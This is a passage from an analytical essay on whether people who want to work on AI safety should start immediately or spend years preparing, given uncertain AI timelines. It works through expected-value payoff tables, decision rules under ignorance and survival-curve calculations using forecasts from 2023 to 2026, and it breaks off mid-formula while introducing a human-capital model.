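# Choosing a career when short AI timelines could leave the chosen path with almost no impact

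## How a career can end up with almost no impact

People who want their work to influence how advanced AI turns out do not know how long they have. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the world before this decade ends, while others expect it around the middle of the century or later. A career plan that suits one of these timelines may have almost no impact if the other proves correct.

A first-year university student in 2026 could leave now, spend a few months learning about AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes), and look for work in it. Or she could finish her degree, perhaps add a doctorate, and enter the field in the 2030s able to contribute far more. Her years of study may achieve nothing if AI transforms the world in 2028, but if that happens in 2045, she may have lost most of her potential impact by leaving early. Putting off the choice doesn't avoid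 the problem, because someone who does neither contributes nothing whenever AI arrives. She has to choose knowing only how likely each date is.

AI timelines are a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. People often give a single year instead, usually the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples of transformative AI, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals diverged from ours, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this level for planning purposes, because work that comes to fruition afterwards will probably face serious disruption.

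Impact is the difference a person's work makes to outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. A researcher who takes a post that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled has little impact through that post, however good the research. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raise a person's later impact. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours encouraged readers of its *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) to build career capital, partly because most people reach their peak productivity only between the ages of 40 and 60. A student who is 19 in 2026 will not reach that age range until 2047.

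On a sprint path, someone tries to contribute immediately, using skills they already have or can gain in months. On an investment path, they spend years building career capital before having most of their impact. Real careers mix the two (a doctoral student may publish something useful in the second year, and a first job brings contacts), but comparing the extremes makes the trade-off clearer.

The standard way to compare them is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the products. For a career path *a*,

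expected impact of *a* = Σₜ P(T = t) × Iₐ(t)

where T is the year in which transformative AI arrives, P(T = t) is the probability that this year is t, and Iₐ(t) is the impact the path would have in that case. A plan with one chance in ten of achieving 100 units, and otherwise nothing, has an expected impact of 10. So does a plan that is certain to achieve 10. Yet the person on the first plan will most likely achieve nothing at all. "Almost no impact" can therefore describe how a career turns out or what it was worth in expectation beforehand, and a path that often ends in the former may still do well on the latter.

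### Three ways to reach zero

Most obviously, a career can have almost no impact because the person is ready too late. Suppose the student finishes a doctorate on controlling AI systems in 2034, but the companies building the decisive systems settled how to train and control them in 2031. She may be excellent at the work, and someone may even employ her to do it, but the decisions it could have shaped have already been made.

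A skill can also become obsolete while the outcome is still open. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder. A company building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human abilities across the board) reaches it when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. On that median, someone who began a four-year computer science degree in 2026, intending to write software for safety teams, would graduate about two years after the milestone. The degree could still have some value, because a company that would give up its engineers before its AI may still benefit from having both. Skills also don't all become obsolete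 at the same rate. A regulator's authority, for example, comes with the office, and an AI would not gain it by drafting better rules.

Finally, a person may be ready in time, with a skill that still matters, and never get a position where they can use it. The clearest case is a failed job search, but an adviser whose minister ignores every memo has little more impact. This can happen without fast AI progress, and as easily on a sprint path as on an investment path.

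Three dates determine how long a career is useful. Let *r* be the date when the person is ready and in a position to act, *o* the date when AI does the same work so well that the person adds nothing, and *c* the date after which human choices can no longer change the outcome. The useful period runs from *r* until *o* or *c*, whichever comes first, so its length is min(*o*, *c*) − *r*, or zero if *r* comes too late. Someone who never gets a position has no *r* and therefore no useful period. Sprinting into a role brings *r* forward, while investing in more preparation pushes it back in the hope of achieving more in each year that remains. Cutting a year of preparation helps someone who would otherwise be ready too late, but someone whose skill AI would make obsolete may need a different one. Neither change does much for someone who can't get hired.

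### Why the last chance may come before transformative AI

The date *c* is what the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things go. It is distinct from the date when transformative AI arrives. Mowshowitz also separates it from other dates that people tend to run together, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, the first effects in the physical world, and the moment when humans drop out of AI research.

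The best chance to influence how AI turns out may come early, because AI research could be automated. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, defines a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Such a system could design its own successors. If its developers had failed to align it, meaning to give it the goals they intended, those successors would probably drift further from those goals with each round of development. Human safety researchers would therefore have most of their influence before the system was put to work, when labour markets and governments might look much as they do now. A researcher who arrived a few months later would be too late to influence the decision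 to use the system, even though transformative AI had not yet arrived.

The work also has to be finished some time before *c*, because adoption and enforcement take time. A safety technique protects no one until engineers adopt it, and a law does little until somebody enforces it.

Transformative AI could also arrive before the point of no return. AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress is transformative by Ord's standard, but parliaments, courts and companies might go on making choices that matter for years afterwards. Similarly, an AI could be able to take over before it does so. Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic but unlikely that we will pass the point of no return during 2027.

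### Forecasts in late 2026

The most dramatic recent change in forecasts followed a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

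It is hard for outsiders to judge how reliable the METR estimate is. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then released more detailed data on its own models, which showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The results concern different companies, so both could be right. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

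Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts a lower threshold that he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In December 2025, he saw a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI, covering the whole range of human cognition, following three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In September 2026, he was still "comfortable" with the 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

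Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a much stricter definition of AGI, a system with every cognitive capability humans have, up to inventing something like general relativity. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he was saying two to three, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepted the definition in June 2026 and concluded that AGI would not come this decade. In November, Mother Jones reported that one of Anthropic's in-house mathematicians had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof does not settle the matter, because Hassabis's definition requires inventing a famous conjecture rather than solving one, but it does make AGI look closer than it did in June.

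LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a far later date. In an April and May 2026 survey, its median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). There is some reason to shift that date earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though experts had underestimated it too. It is unclear how far to shift the date, since errors about the next year or two may not carry over to a forecast decades ahead.

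Ord's distribution, which predates the November updates, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI. Its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later.

Other forecasts are also wide. Earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo, whom people often cite as a believer in short timelines, published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord describes it, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forecasts on the site Metaculus have the same lopsided shape, with a near-term peak and a long tail. Even the November update implies a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will not have arrived by the start of 2028.

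Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and a narrow forecast gives very little chance to the possibility that some of those who disagree with it are right. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Legg's minimal AGI and the LEAP panel's threshold are different events, and they could arrive years apart without anyone having been wrong. But forecasts still vary widely when everybody answers the same question. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 80% intervals of their combined forecasts ran from years to centuries.

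The student would finish a four-year degree in 2030, eight years before Ord's median date for transformative AI and probably about three years after the date the AI Futures Project forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher.

### Students who have already left

Some people have acted on the early dates. In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* (2025), Landymore reported on Forbes interviews with current and former students. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had been active in the university's AI safety club, argued that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college is "one year subtracted from your short career."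 Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

A few named people cannot show how common such decisions are, and their motives vary. 24sata's *Strah od 'superinteligentne' AI tjera studente Harvarda i MIT-a da napuste faks*, a Croatian account of the same Forbes report, describes some students who leave to work on making AI safer and others who fear that automation will overtake them before they enter the job market. Only the first group is making a bet about impact, since the second may just want to earn a living while they can.

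Career advisers have also changed their advice. By 2026, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary, advice from 80,000 Hours covered three timelines for AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, from a couple of years to a few decades, and set out the implications of each. It also included a playbook for moving into work on AI risk within months.

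## Comparing two paths with a payoff table

The first-year student who is deciding whether to leave university could start with a rough calculation. Suppose she sorts all the possible dates into two groups. If timelines are short, AI transforms the world before her training pays off. If they are medium, she has time to finish and then work for some years. She guesses how much each path would achieve in each case, in arbitrary units of impact:

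| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint path | 5 | 2 |
| Investment path | 0 | 50 |

She made up all four numbers, though she had reasons for them. If timelines are short, a sprinter would compete with more experienced people but still contribute something, while an investor would run out of time. If timelines are medium, she thinks a sprinter would have used up her savings and energy early and would lack the foundations for deeper work.

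If she considers the two cases equally likely, the expected impacts are:

sprint path: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

investment path: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

The investment path has about seven times the expected impact, despite a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If she is 80% confident that timelines are short, its expected impact is still higher, at 10 versus 4.4.

### The break-even probability

How confident would she have to be before sprinting became the better bet? Let *p* be the probability of short timelines, let *S* stand for the sprint path's payoffs and *I* for the investment path's. The two paths have equal expected impact when

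p × S(short) + (1 − p) × S(medium) = p × I(short) + (1 − p) × I(medium)

Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = [I(medium) − S(medium)] / [S(short) − I(short)]

The left side is the odds of short timelines. On the right, the numerator is what she gains by investing if timelines are medium, and the denominator is what she loses by investing if they are short. With her numbers, the right side is 48/5, or odds of 9.6 to 1, so the break-even probability of short timelines is 48/53, about 91%. She should sprint only if she thinks short timelines are more likely than that.

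Only the differences within each column affect the choice, so she doesn't have to know how well the world would do without her. Adding 1,000 to both entries in a column doesn't change which path is better, and neither does doubling every number in the table.

She needs to compare the 91% with the probability that it will be too late by 2034, when she would finish her doctorate. That probability must be higher than the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI, which covers only the time before 2028. Before the November update, even Kokotajlo's distribution left at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, so its chance of arrival by 2034 was below 90%. Someone whose forecast has shifted as much as the group's did in November might now put it above 91%.

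There are reasons to hesitate before claiming that much confidence. Less than three months before the update, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report. That forecast underestimated AI, but it shows how far a careful forecast can miss within three months. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the short forecasts overestimate AI. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and between June and October 2026 the length of task it could reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the best-known scenarios predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration prompted the November update, so his argument only partly answers that update.

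### How much rests on the invented numbers

The 91% is no more solid than the payoffs behind it. Changing them one at a time, and then two together, gives:

| Change to the table | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Investment under medium timelines: 50 becomes 10 | 62% |
| Sprint under short timelines: 5 becomes 20 | 71% |
| Both of these changes | 29% |
| Sprint under medium timelines: 2 becomes 30 | 80% |
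| Investment under short timelines: 0 becomes 3 | 96% |

The sprint path's 5 could be too low. According to Qureshi's summary, Todd argues that AI risk involves much more than technical alignment, so people without technical training have many ways to contribute. Some of these need no preparation. In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, Jurkovic (2026) proposes an indefinite school strike to demand a pause in AI development. The student would sit outside a government building, hand out flyers, talk to passers-by and make videos. The effect is hard to predict, and Jurkovic presents the strike as a first idea that others could probably improve on. Jurkovic also warns strikers to consider their educational standing, because timelines might be long after all. A milder version, in which a class walks out at a set time, would barely interrupt anyone's studies, so it would raise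 the investment path's 0 as well as the sprint path's 5 and may leave the comparison about the same.

The sprint path's 2 is the strangest entry in the table. If the student starts work at the beginning of 2027, she achieves 5 units in about a year if AI transforms the world in 2028, but only 2 units in 18 years if that happens in 2045. This could happen if her money ran out and she left the field, or if early work mattered much less when AI was still far away. But if she keeps her job, she goes on learning while her employers pay her. If experience alone would bring her to 30 units by 2045, the break-even probability falls to 80%.

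Most of the case for investing comes from the 50. It is ten times what she would achieve by sprinting under short timelines, which isn't implausible in itself, because she would have 11 years to work between 2034 and 2045 instead of one. It is harder to justify against the sprint path in the same column, where she would achieve 2 units in 18 years. To achieve 50 in 11 years, she would have to be about 40 times as productive per year as on that path.

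A few things could make preparation worth ten times as much. Certain jobs might be open only to people with a credential, so earning it would give her a real chance of getting one of those jobs. Seniority could also increase her impact, since an official who signs off on a rule may have more influence than a hundred interns who comment on the draft. Or she might spend her career bringing other people into the field. Ten recruits as good as she is would multiply her impact tenfold, provided they would not have joined without her.

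Each of these explanations has a weak point. Many of the students who prepare alongside her will be able to do the same work by 2034, so her contribution may be easier to replace. Seniority takes time, and in 2045 she would be 38, still younger than the ages at which 80,000 Hours expects most people to peak. The table entry also has to average over her chances of failure. If she would achieve 50 in a position that one applicant in five gets, and nothing otherwise, the correct entry is 10.

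This one entry can change the choice. Someone who gives short timelines a 70% chance should stay at university if the entry is 50 and leave if it is 10. She would probably learn more by asking mid-career people what their training made possible than by refining her forecast from 70% to 75%.

### Doing nothing

A third row represents the student who never chooses and carries on with something unrelated:

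| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint path | 5 | 2 |
| Investment path | 0 | 50 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Sprinting is better than doing nothing in both columns. Investing is better than doing nothing under medium timelines and no worse under short ones. Both paths therefore dominate doing nothing, meaning that each does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The econometrician Charles Manski reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision theorists agree on ruling out dominated options, and that the hard part is choosing among the options that remain.

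This argument works without probabilities, so uncertainty about timelines isn't a reason to ignore it. But it depends on the zeros in the table being right, and they can be wrong in two ways.

Work can do harm. An inexperienced researcher might publish a technique that helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, or a clumsy campaigner might make a minister less willing to listen to a better proposal later. Suppose the sprint path's payoff under medium timelines is −3 instead of 2. Sprinting then no longer dominates doing nothing, so a person who might do harm has to consider how likely short timelines are. Sprinting has the higher expected impact only if the probability of short timelines is above 3/8, or about 38%.

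Alternatively, someone's present work may already be worth something. A software engineer could, for example, give a large part of her salary to a safety organisation, which uses it to employ a researcher. Her donations might be worth 4 units under short timelines and 8 under medium ones, because she would keep giving for longer. Staying in her job would then beat the sprint path unless she were more than about 86% confident of short timelines. It would still be worth far less than an investment path worth 50, if she had one.

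The current job in the table may be unrelated to AI. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a November 2026 appeal from 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez urges people who expect superintelligence within a year or two to move into AI safety immediately. Rodriguez used to answer less firmly when people asked about switching, partly because so many of them were already saving children's lives or preventing cruelty to animals. The appeal rests on the view that 2027 may be the last year in which most people can make a difference. A reader who shares that view still has to compare the new job with the current one, which for an aid worker has some payoffs above zero.

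### Choosing without probabilities

The student may not trust any probability she could write down. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without probabilities, and the two best known lead to opposite choices here.

Under maximin, she chooses the path whose worst outcome is best. The worst she can do by sprinting is 2 and the worst she can do by investing is 0, so she sprints. Under minimax regret, she first works out how far each option falls short of the best available option in each case. This shortfall is its regret. She then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, and invests:

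| | Regret if short | Regret if medium | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint path | 0 | 48 | 48 | 2 |
| Investment path | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Doing nothing | 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Maximin compares paths only by their worst payoffs. She would still have to sprint if the investment path's 50 became 50 million. She would also have to rate investing no higher than doing nothing, since both have a worst payoff of 0, even though investing could not do worse and might achieve a great deal.

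Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, illustrates the same complaint with a discarded plastic bag. Someone offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters written on it in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. A follower of maximin refuses. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the attitude behind the rule as extreme risk aversion, in which the worst case decides the matter however improbable it is. Maximin makes sense against an opponent who will respond with whatever hurts you most, but the date of transformative AI doesn't depend on which path one student picks.

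Minimax regret is more sensible, because it takes account of what she could have gained. It assumes that the person cannot assign probabilities, is extremely pessimistic about how much she will regret, and will later learn which case was true (Bonanno 2021, *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*). The last assumption often fails for careers. A sprinter in 2045 will know that timelines were not short, but she will never find out what her doctorate would have led to. Bonanno also reviews experiments in which people tended to prefer options that kept them from learning what the alternative would have brought.

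Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) uses "maximum regret" to mean how far a choice could fall below the best one, whether or not the person ever knows it. For someone who cares about her impact, this definition is better than treating regret as a feeling. She can avoid some of the feeling by never finding out, but the 48 units would still be lost.

A more serious problem is that an option she would never choose can change her decision. Suppose she could also stake the reputation of AI safety on a public prediction that AI will transform the world by 2028. This would achieve 52 units if timelines were short and do 10 units of harm if they were medium. Adding this option raises the investment path's regret under short timelines from 5 to 52. The sprint path's largest regret is still 48 and the new option's is 60, so she should now sprint under the rule, even though the payoffs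 of her two original paths haven't changed.

Manski does not think this is a reason to abandon the rule, citing Amartya Sen's argument that such consistency conditions are not a sound basis for judging a decision rule. In Sen's example, a polite guest might leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there were two. The guest has a good reason, because the second apple changes what taking one means. But the option of making a reckless prediction does not change what the student's degree would achieve, so Sen's argument does little to defend the rule in her case.

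Both rules also depend heavily on which cases she lists, as Anderson and Zachary point out. If she added a one-in-a-thousand scenario in which sprinting achieved 60 units and investing achieved none, the investment path's largest regret would rise to 60, and minimizing the largest regret would mean sprinting. The same scenario would add only 0.06 to the sprint path's expected value.

Manski shows that a planner who uses minimax regret to choose between two treatments for a group should often give some people each treatment, which limits the damage from either kind of mistake. If 53 students faced the same table and their impacts added up, sending 48 down the investment path and 5 down the sprint path would give the smallest maximum regret. One student can't split her time between the paths as effectively, because half a doctorate may be worth much less than half as much as a full one.

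Mowshowitz advises against plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027, and against plans that fail without a fallback if they do. By that standard, the investment path is a bad plan for anyone. Splitting also suggests reading the advice as a standard for a community, which can meet it even if some of its members would achieve nothing in one of the two cases.

### Why expected value is the usual default

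The main argument for using probabilities is that people who give them up violate certain reasonable conditions on choice. Anderson and Zachary summarise a series of theorems, beginning with the statistician Leonard Savage's in 1954, which show that anyone whose choices satisfy these conditions acts as if she had probabilities and maximised expected utility, where utility measures how good she considers each outcome. Maximising expected *impact* also requires counting the fiftieth unit of impact as much as the first, which a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would not do.

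Schwarz also presents a proof by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson that no rule for choosing without probabilities can meet all of five conditions it might be expected to meet. Preferences should not run in circles, adding an option should not alter how two others compare, and a dominated option should lose. Two options that differ only in which case brings which payoff should rank equally, and splitting one case into two should not change the ranking. Schwarz thinks every rule that truly ignores probabilities is terrible, but concedes that the proof doesn't establish this, since philosophers have disputed several of the conditions.

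Using even odds in place of a forecast also makes the probabilities depend on how the student divides up the timelines. If she split medium timelines into the 2030s and the 2040s and treated all three cases as equally likely, the probability of short timelines would drop from a half to a third, although she had learned nothing about AI.

She only needs to know which side of the break-even point her probability falls on, not its exact value. If every probability she finds credible lies between 20% and 80%, her original table favours investing across that whole range. But if the investment path is worth only 10, the break-even point of 62% falls inside the range, and she has to think harder about timelines.

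She can maximise expected value and still care about regret, since Anderson and Zachary note that minimising *expected* regret always leads to the same choice. At even odds, her expected regret is 24 if she sprints and 2.5 if she invests. The difference of 21.5 is the same as the difference between the expected values, which are 3.5 for sprinting and 25 for investing.

### What the table leaves out

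Two columns only roughly represent a distribution over many dates. Suppose she would finish a degree in 2030 or a doctorate in 2034. If the transformation comes in 2032, the degree leaves her about two years to work before it, but she would still be working on the doctorate. She needs to calculate how much time each plan would leave her, and labeling 2032 "short" or "medium" skips that calculation.

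The table also fixes the payoffs in advance, though they depend partly on what people do. Thousands of others are making the same choice, and if most of them sprint, one more sprinter may add little while experienced people become scarce. The student's own work could even affect whether timelines turn out short or long. Jurkovic's strikers want a pause, and if they won one, timelines would lengthen and staying at school would be worth more.

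In the table, the student also chooses once, in 2026, and can never change her mind. Real students can take a year's leave, or drop out after their second year because of something they learned in the first. The table has no row for a student who stays enrolled while watching for signs that AI is about to take over its own development.

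## How much value a delay costs

To work out how much time each plan would leave her, the student needs a survival probability for each date, which is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then. These probabilities form a survival curve when plotted against time, starting at 100% and falling as possible arrival dates pass.

### A calculation from 2023

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used one point on such a curve to estimate how much of a career's value would remain after a six-year delay. Metaculus forecasters then had a median of July 2027 for one of the site's questions about AGI. They gave a 9% chance that AI meeting the question's definition already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away. If it did not exist yet, the chance of six more years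 without it was 41/91, or 45%. Assuming that work is worthless once AGI arrives, Lawsen concluded that the delay would keep 45% of the career's value, so it would be worthwhile if it made the person's work more than about 2.2 times as valuable.

Lawsen wanted to stop people from treating a median as a deadline. Someone who read July 2027 as the arrival date would have thought a six-year PhD starting in 2023 worthless, even though on the same forecast it would have been worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact. Lawsen also thought nobody can forecast this kind of event reliably, so a sensible person would spread the probability more widely than Metaculus did.

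Today, the same calculation gives different answers depending on which of two Metaculus questions is used, one with a lower bar for AGI and one with a higher bar. On the lower one, which Lawsen probably used, forecasters in 2026 had a median of September 2027 and gave a 75% chance of arrival by November 2029. If someone starts a six-year delay in January 2027, the chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it is probably below 25%, so the delay would have to make her work more than four times as valuable to be worthwhile. But the lower bar is a poor guide to when work stops mattering. Lawsen granted, in reply to a reader, that work done after AGI probably isn't worth zero, especially on Metaculus's definitions.

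The median forecast for reaching the higher bar was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Interpolating between those dates gives about a 40% chance that the bar will still be unmet in January 2033, so the delay would have to make her work about 2.5 times as valuable to be worthwhile. Lawsen's original figure was similar, but it was for a lower bar.

The delay would lose much less value under the LEAP expert panel's forecasts. Their median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the forecast is a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, and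 about a 90% chance that a six-year delay ends before AGI arrives.

At the other extreme, even a one-year delay loses a lot of expected value. Under the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues, someone who spends 2027 preparing has a 35–65% chance of finishing before top-expert-dominating AI arrives. By Lawsen's method, that year would have to make her later work 1.5 to 2.9 times as valuable to make up for the delay.

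### Counting the years that remain

Lawsen's method gives a career full credit if the person starts it before AGI arrives, no matter how long she then works. A person who finishes preparing in January 2029 gets full credit even if AGI arrives that March, after she has worked for only two months. Someone who starts immediately gets the same credit whether AGI arrives next year or in 2060.

Suppose instead that every year of work before AI arrives is worth the same. The value of starting at a given time is then proportional to the average number of years left to work, counting zero if AI has already come. Two invented forecasts show how much this matters. Each has four equally likely arrival dates:

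| Years until AI arrives | Chance of more than six years | Average years of work, starting now | Average years of work, starting in six years | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 16 or 40 | 50% | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 | 50% | 6.5 | 0.75 | 12% |

Lawsen's method gives 50% for both the wide and the narrow forecast. But a person who gets through the six years has a long time left on average under the wide forecast, and a year or two under the narrow one.

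The general formula for the share of value kept after a delay of *d* years is

share kept = S(d) × m(d) / m(0)

where S(d) is the survival probability after *d* years, m(d) is the expected remaining time at that point, given that AI has not arrived, and m(0) is the expected remaining time now. For the wide forecast this is 0.5 × 22/16, or 69%. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the expected remaining time would never change, m(d)/m(0) would equal 1, and Lawsen's figure would be exactly right. Real forecasts tend to have a peak in the next few years and a long tail, so getting past the peak raises the expected remaining time.

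Retirement limits how much a long tail helps. A 40-year-old who will retire in 25 years gains nothing from the last 15 years of the 40-year case, so on the wide forecast she would keep 59% of her value after a six-year delay, instead of 69%.

Applying the formula to actual forecasts means filling in the curve between the few points that forecasters publish, so the results are approximate. These assume a person who will retire 40 years from now:

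| Forecast | Chance that a six-year delay ends in time | Expected working time, starting now | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2023 | 45% | 10 years | 60% |
| Metaculus, 2026, higher bar | 40% | 7–10 years | 45–60% |
| Ord, 2026 | 75% | 19 years | 73% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% | 27 years | 79% |

On Lawsen's own forecast, the delay would have had to make each later year about 1.7 times as productive, not 2.2 times. The second row gives a range because it is unknown how the last quarter of the probability is spread. For the LEAP experts, the correction goes the other way, because a six-year delay leaves at most 34/40, or 85%, of a 40-year career even if AI never arrives.

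If a person's useful period will end before transformative AI arrives, these calculations should count only the time until that period ends. The shares in the table are too high for anyone who expects this.

### When to stop preparing

The student also has to decide how long to prepare, and the same reasoning gives a rule for stopping. Let h(s) be the impact she would have per year after *s* years of preparation, and suppose that she has none until she stops and that h stays fixed afterwards. Her expected impact is then

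V(s) = h(s) × S(s) × m(s)

Preparing a little longer raises h for all the time that remains, which is worth h′(s) × S(s) × m(s) per extra year. It also costs her the work she could have been doing, worth h(s) × S(s). The survival probability appears in both terms and cancels, so she should continue as long as

h′(s) / h(s) > 1 / m(s)

Preparation is worth continuing while her yearly productivity grows faster than one divided by the expected number of years remaining. That means growth of more than 20% a year if she expects five more years, or more than 10% if she expects ten. This rule applies to small delays, and a full-year delay requires slightly more growth. With exactly five years left, a year of study leaves four, which have to be 25% more productive to make up for the lost year.

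If her productivity doubles over seven years, it grows by about 10% a year. That would justify seven years of preparation only if, for most of that time, she expected to have at least ten more years. Her payoff table implied a roughly fortyfold increase, or more than 50% a year. At that rate, she should keep preparing even if she expects to have only two more years.

Progress is rarely so smooth. A degree may add little in its third year and a lot on the day she receives it, because some employers won't consider her without it. If she applies the rule year by year, she might leave just before the most valuable step. For preparation like this, she should compare stopping now with finishing, using the share-kept formula for the whole period. If the chance of arrival is constant and she expects two more years, finishing a degree with one year to go keeps 61% of her value. Staying is worth it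 if the degree makes her at least 1.65 times as productive.

The rule assumes that she learns nothing by working, but a junior researcher or official gets better every year. If a job would raise her productivity by 8% a year and a course would raise it by 15%, the course adds only about 7 percentage points, which is roughly the number she should compare with 1/m. After this correction, a course that seems clearly worthwhile with ten years left may not be.

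### Why uneventful years can lengthen preparation

Under a wide distribution of AI timelines, a person who has already studied for years can have more reason to continue than they had at the start. On the invented forecast of 2, 6, 16 or 40 years, the expected remaining time is 16 years at the outset, and preparation has to raise productivity by 6.3% a year to justify the delay. After two years without transformative AI, the earliest date is ruled out, the expected remaining time rises to almost 19 years, and the required gain falls to 5.4%. After six years it is 4.5%.

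She hasn't made a mistake by preparing for longer than the first year's figure alone suggested. A careful planner could have worked out the later figures at the start, because anyone still studying after six years would be in one of the scenarios with longer AI timelines.

A student who follows this rule may never start work. Suppose that after *t* years without transformative AI, the expected remaining time is also *t* years. The bar for annual productivity growth is then 10% after ten years and 5% after twenty. If her productivity rises slightly faster than in proportion to the time she has studied, it clears the bar every year. Each postponement then increases her expected impact, but postponing forever leaves her with none. Retirement limits this, since a 55-year-old who will stop working at 65 needs at least 10% growth a year however far away AI is. But by that age she may already have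 spent most of her potential career studying.

She has to estimate h′(s)/h(s), the rate at which she is improving, often with advice from teachers who themselves chose to stay in education. A student who enjoys studying can overestimate this rate by a few percentage points and so find a reason to continue every year.

The argument also assumes that the only news is that AI hasn't arrived, but a lot has happened in recent years. The median on what was probably Lawsen's question was July 2027 in January 2023 and September 2027 more than three years later, so the expected date barely changed as it got closer. A student who started a six-year PhD when Lawsen wrote would still have two years left at the start of 2027. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, which Mowshowitz quotes, even moved earlier, from about 2030 to 2027. For someone whose forecast moved that far, further preparation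 now has to offer much more to be worth the delay.

### The economics of a shorter horizon

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. In *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967), Yoram Ben-Porath modelled a person who divides time between earning money and building human capital, the skills that raise future earnings. An extra unit of skill pays off in every remaining year of work. If interest and the fading of skills together reduce the value of a later year by a rate *q*, and a unit of skill earns *w* a year, the extra unit is worth

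w × (1 − e^(−q × years left)) / q

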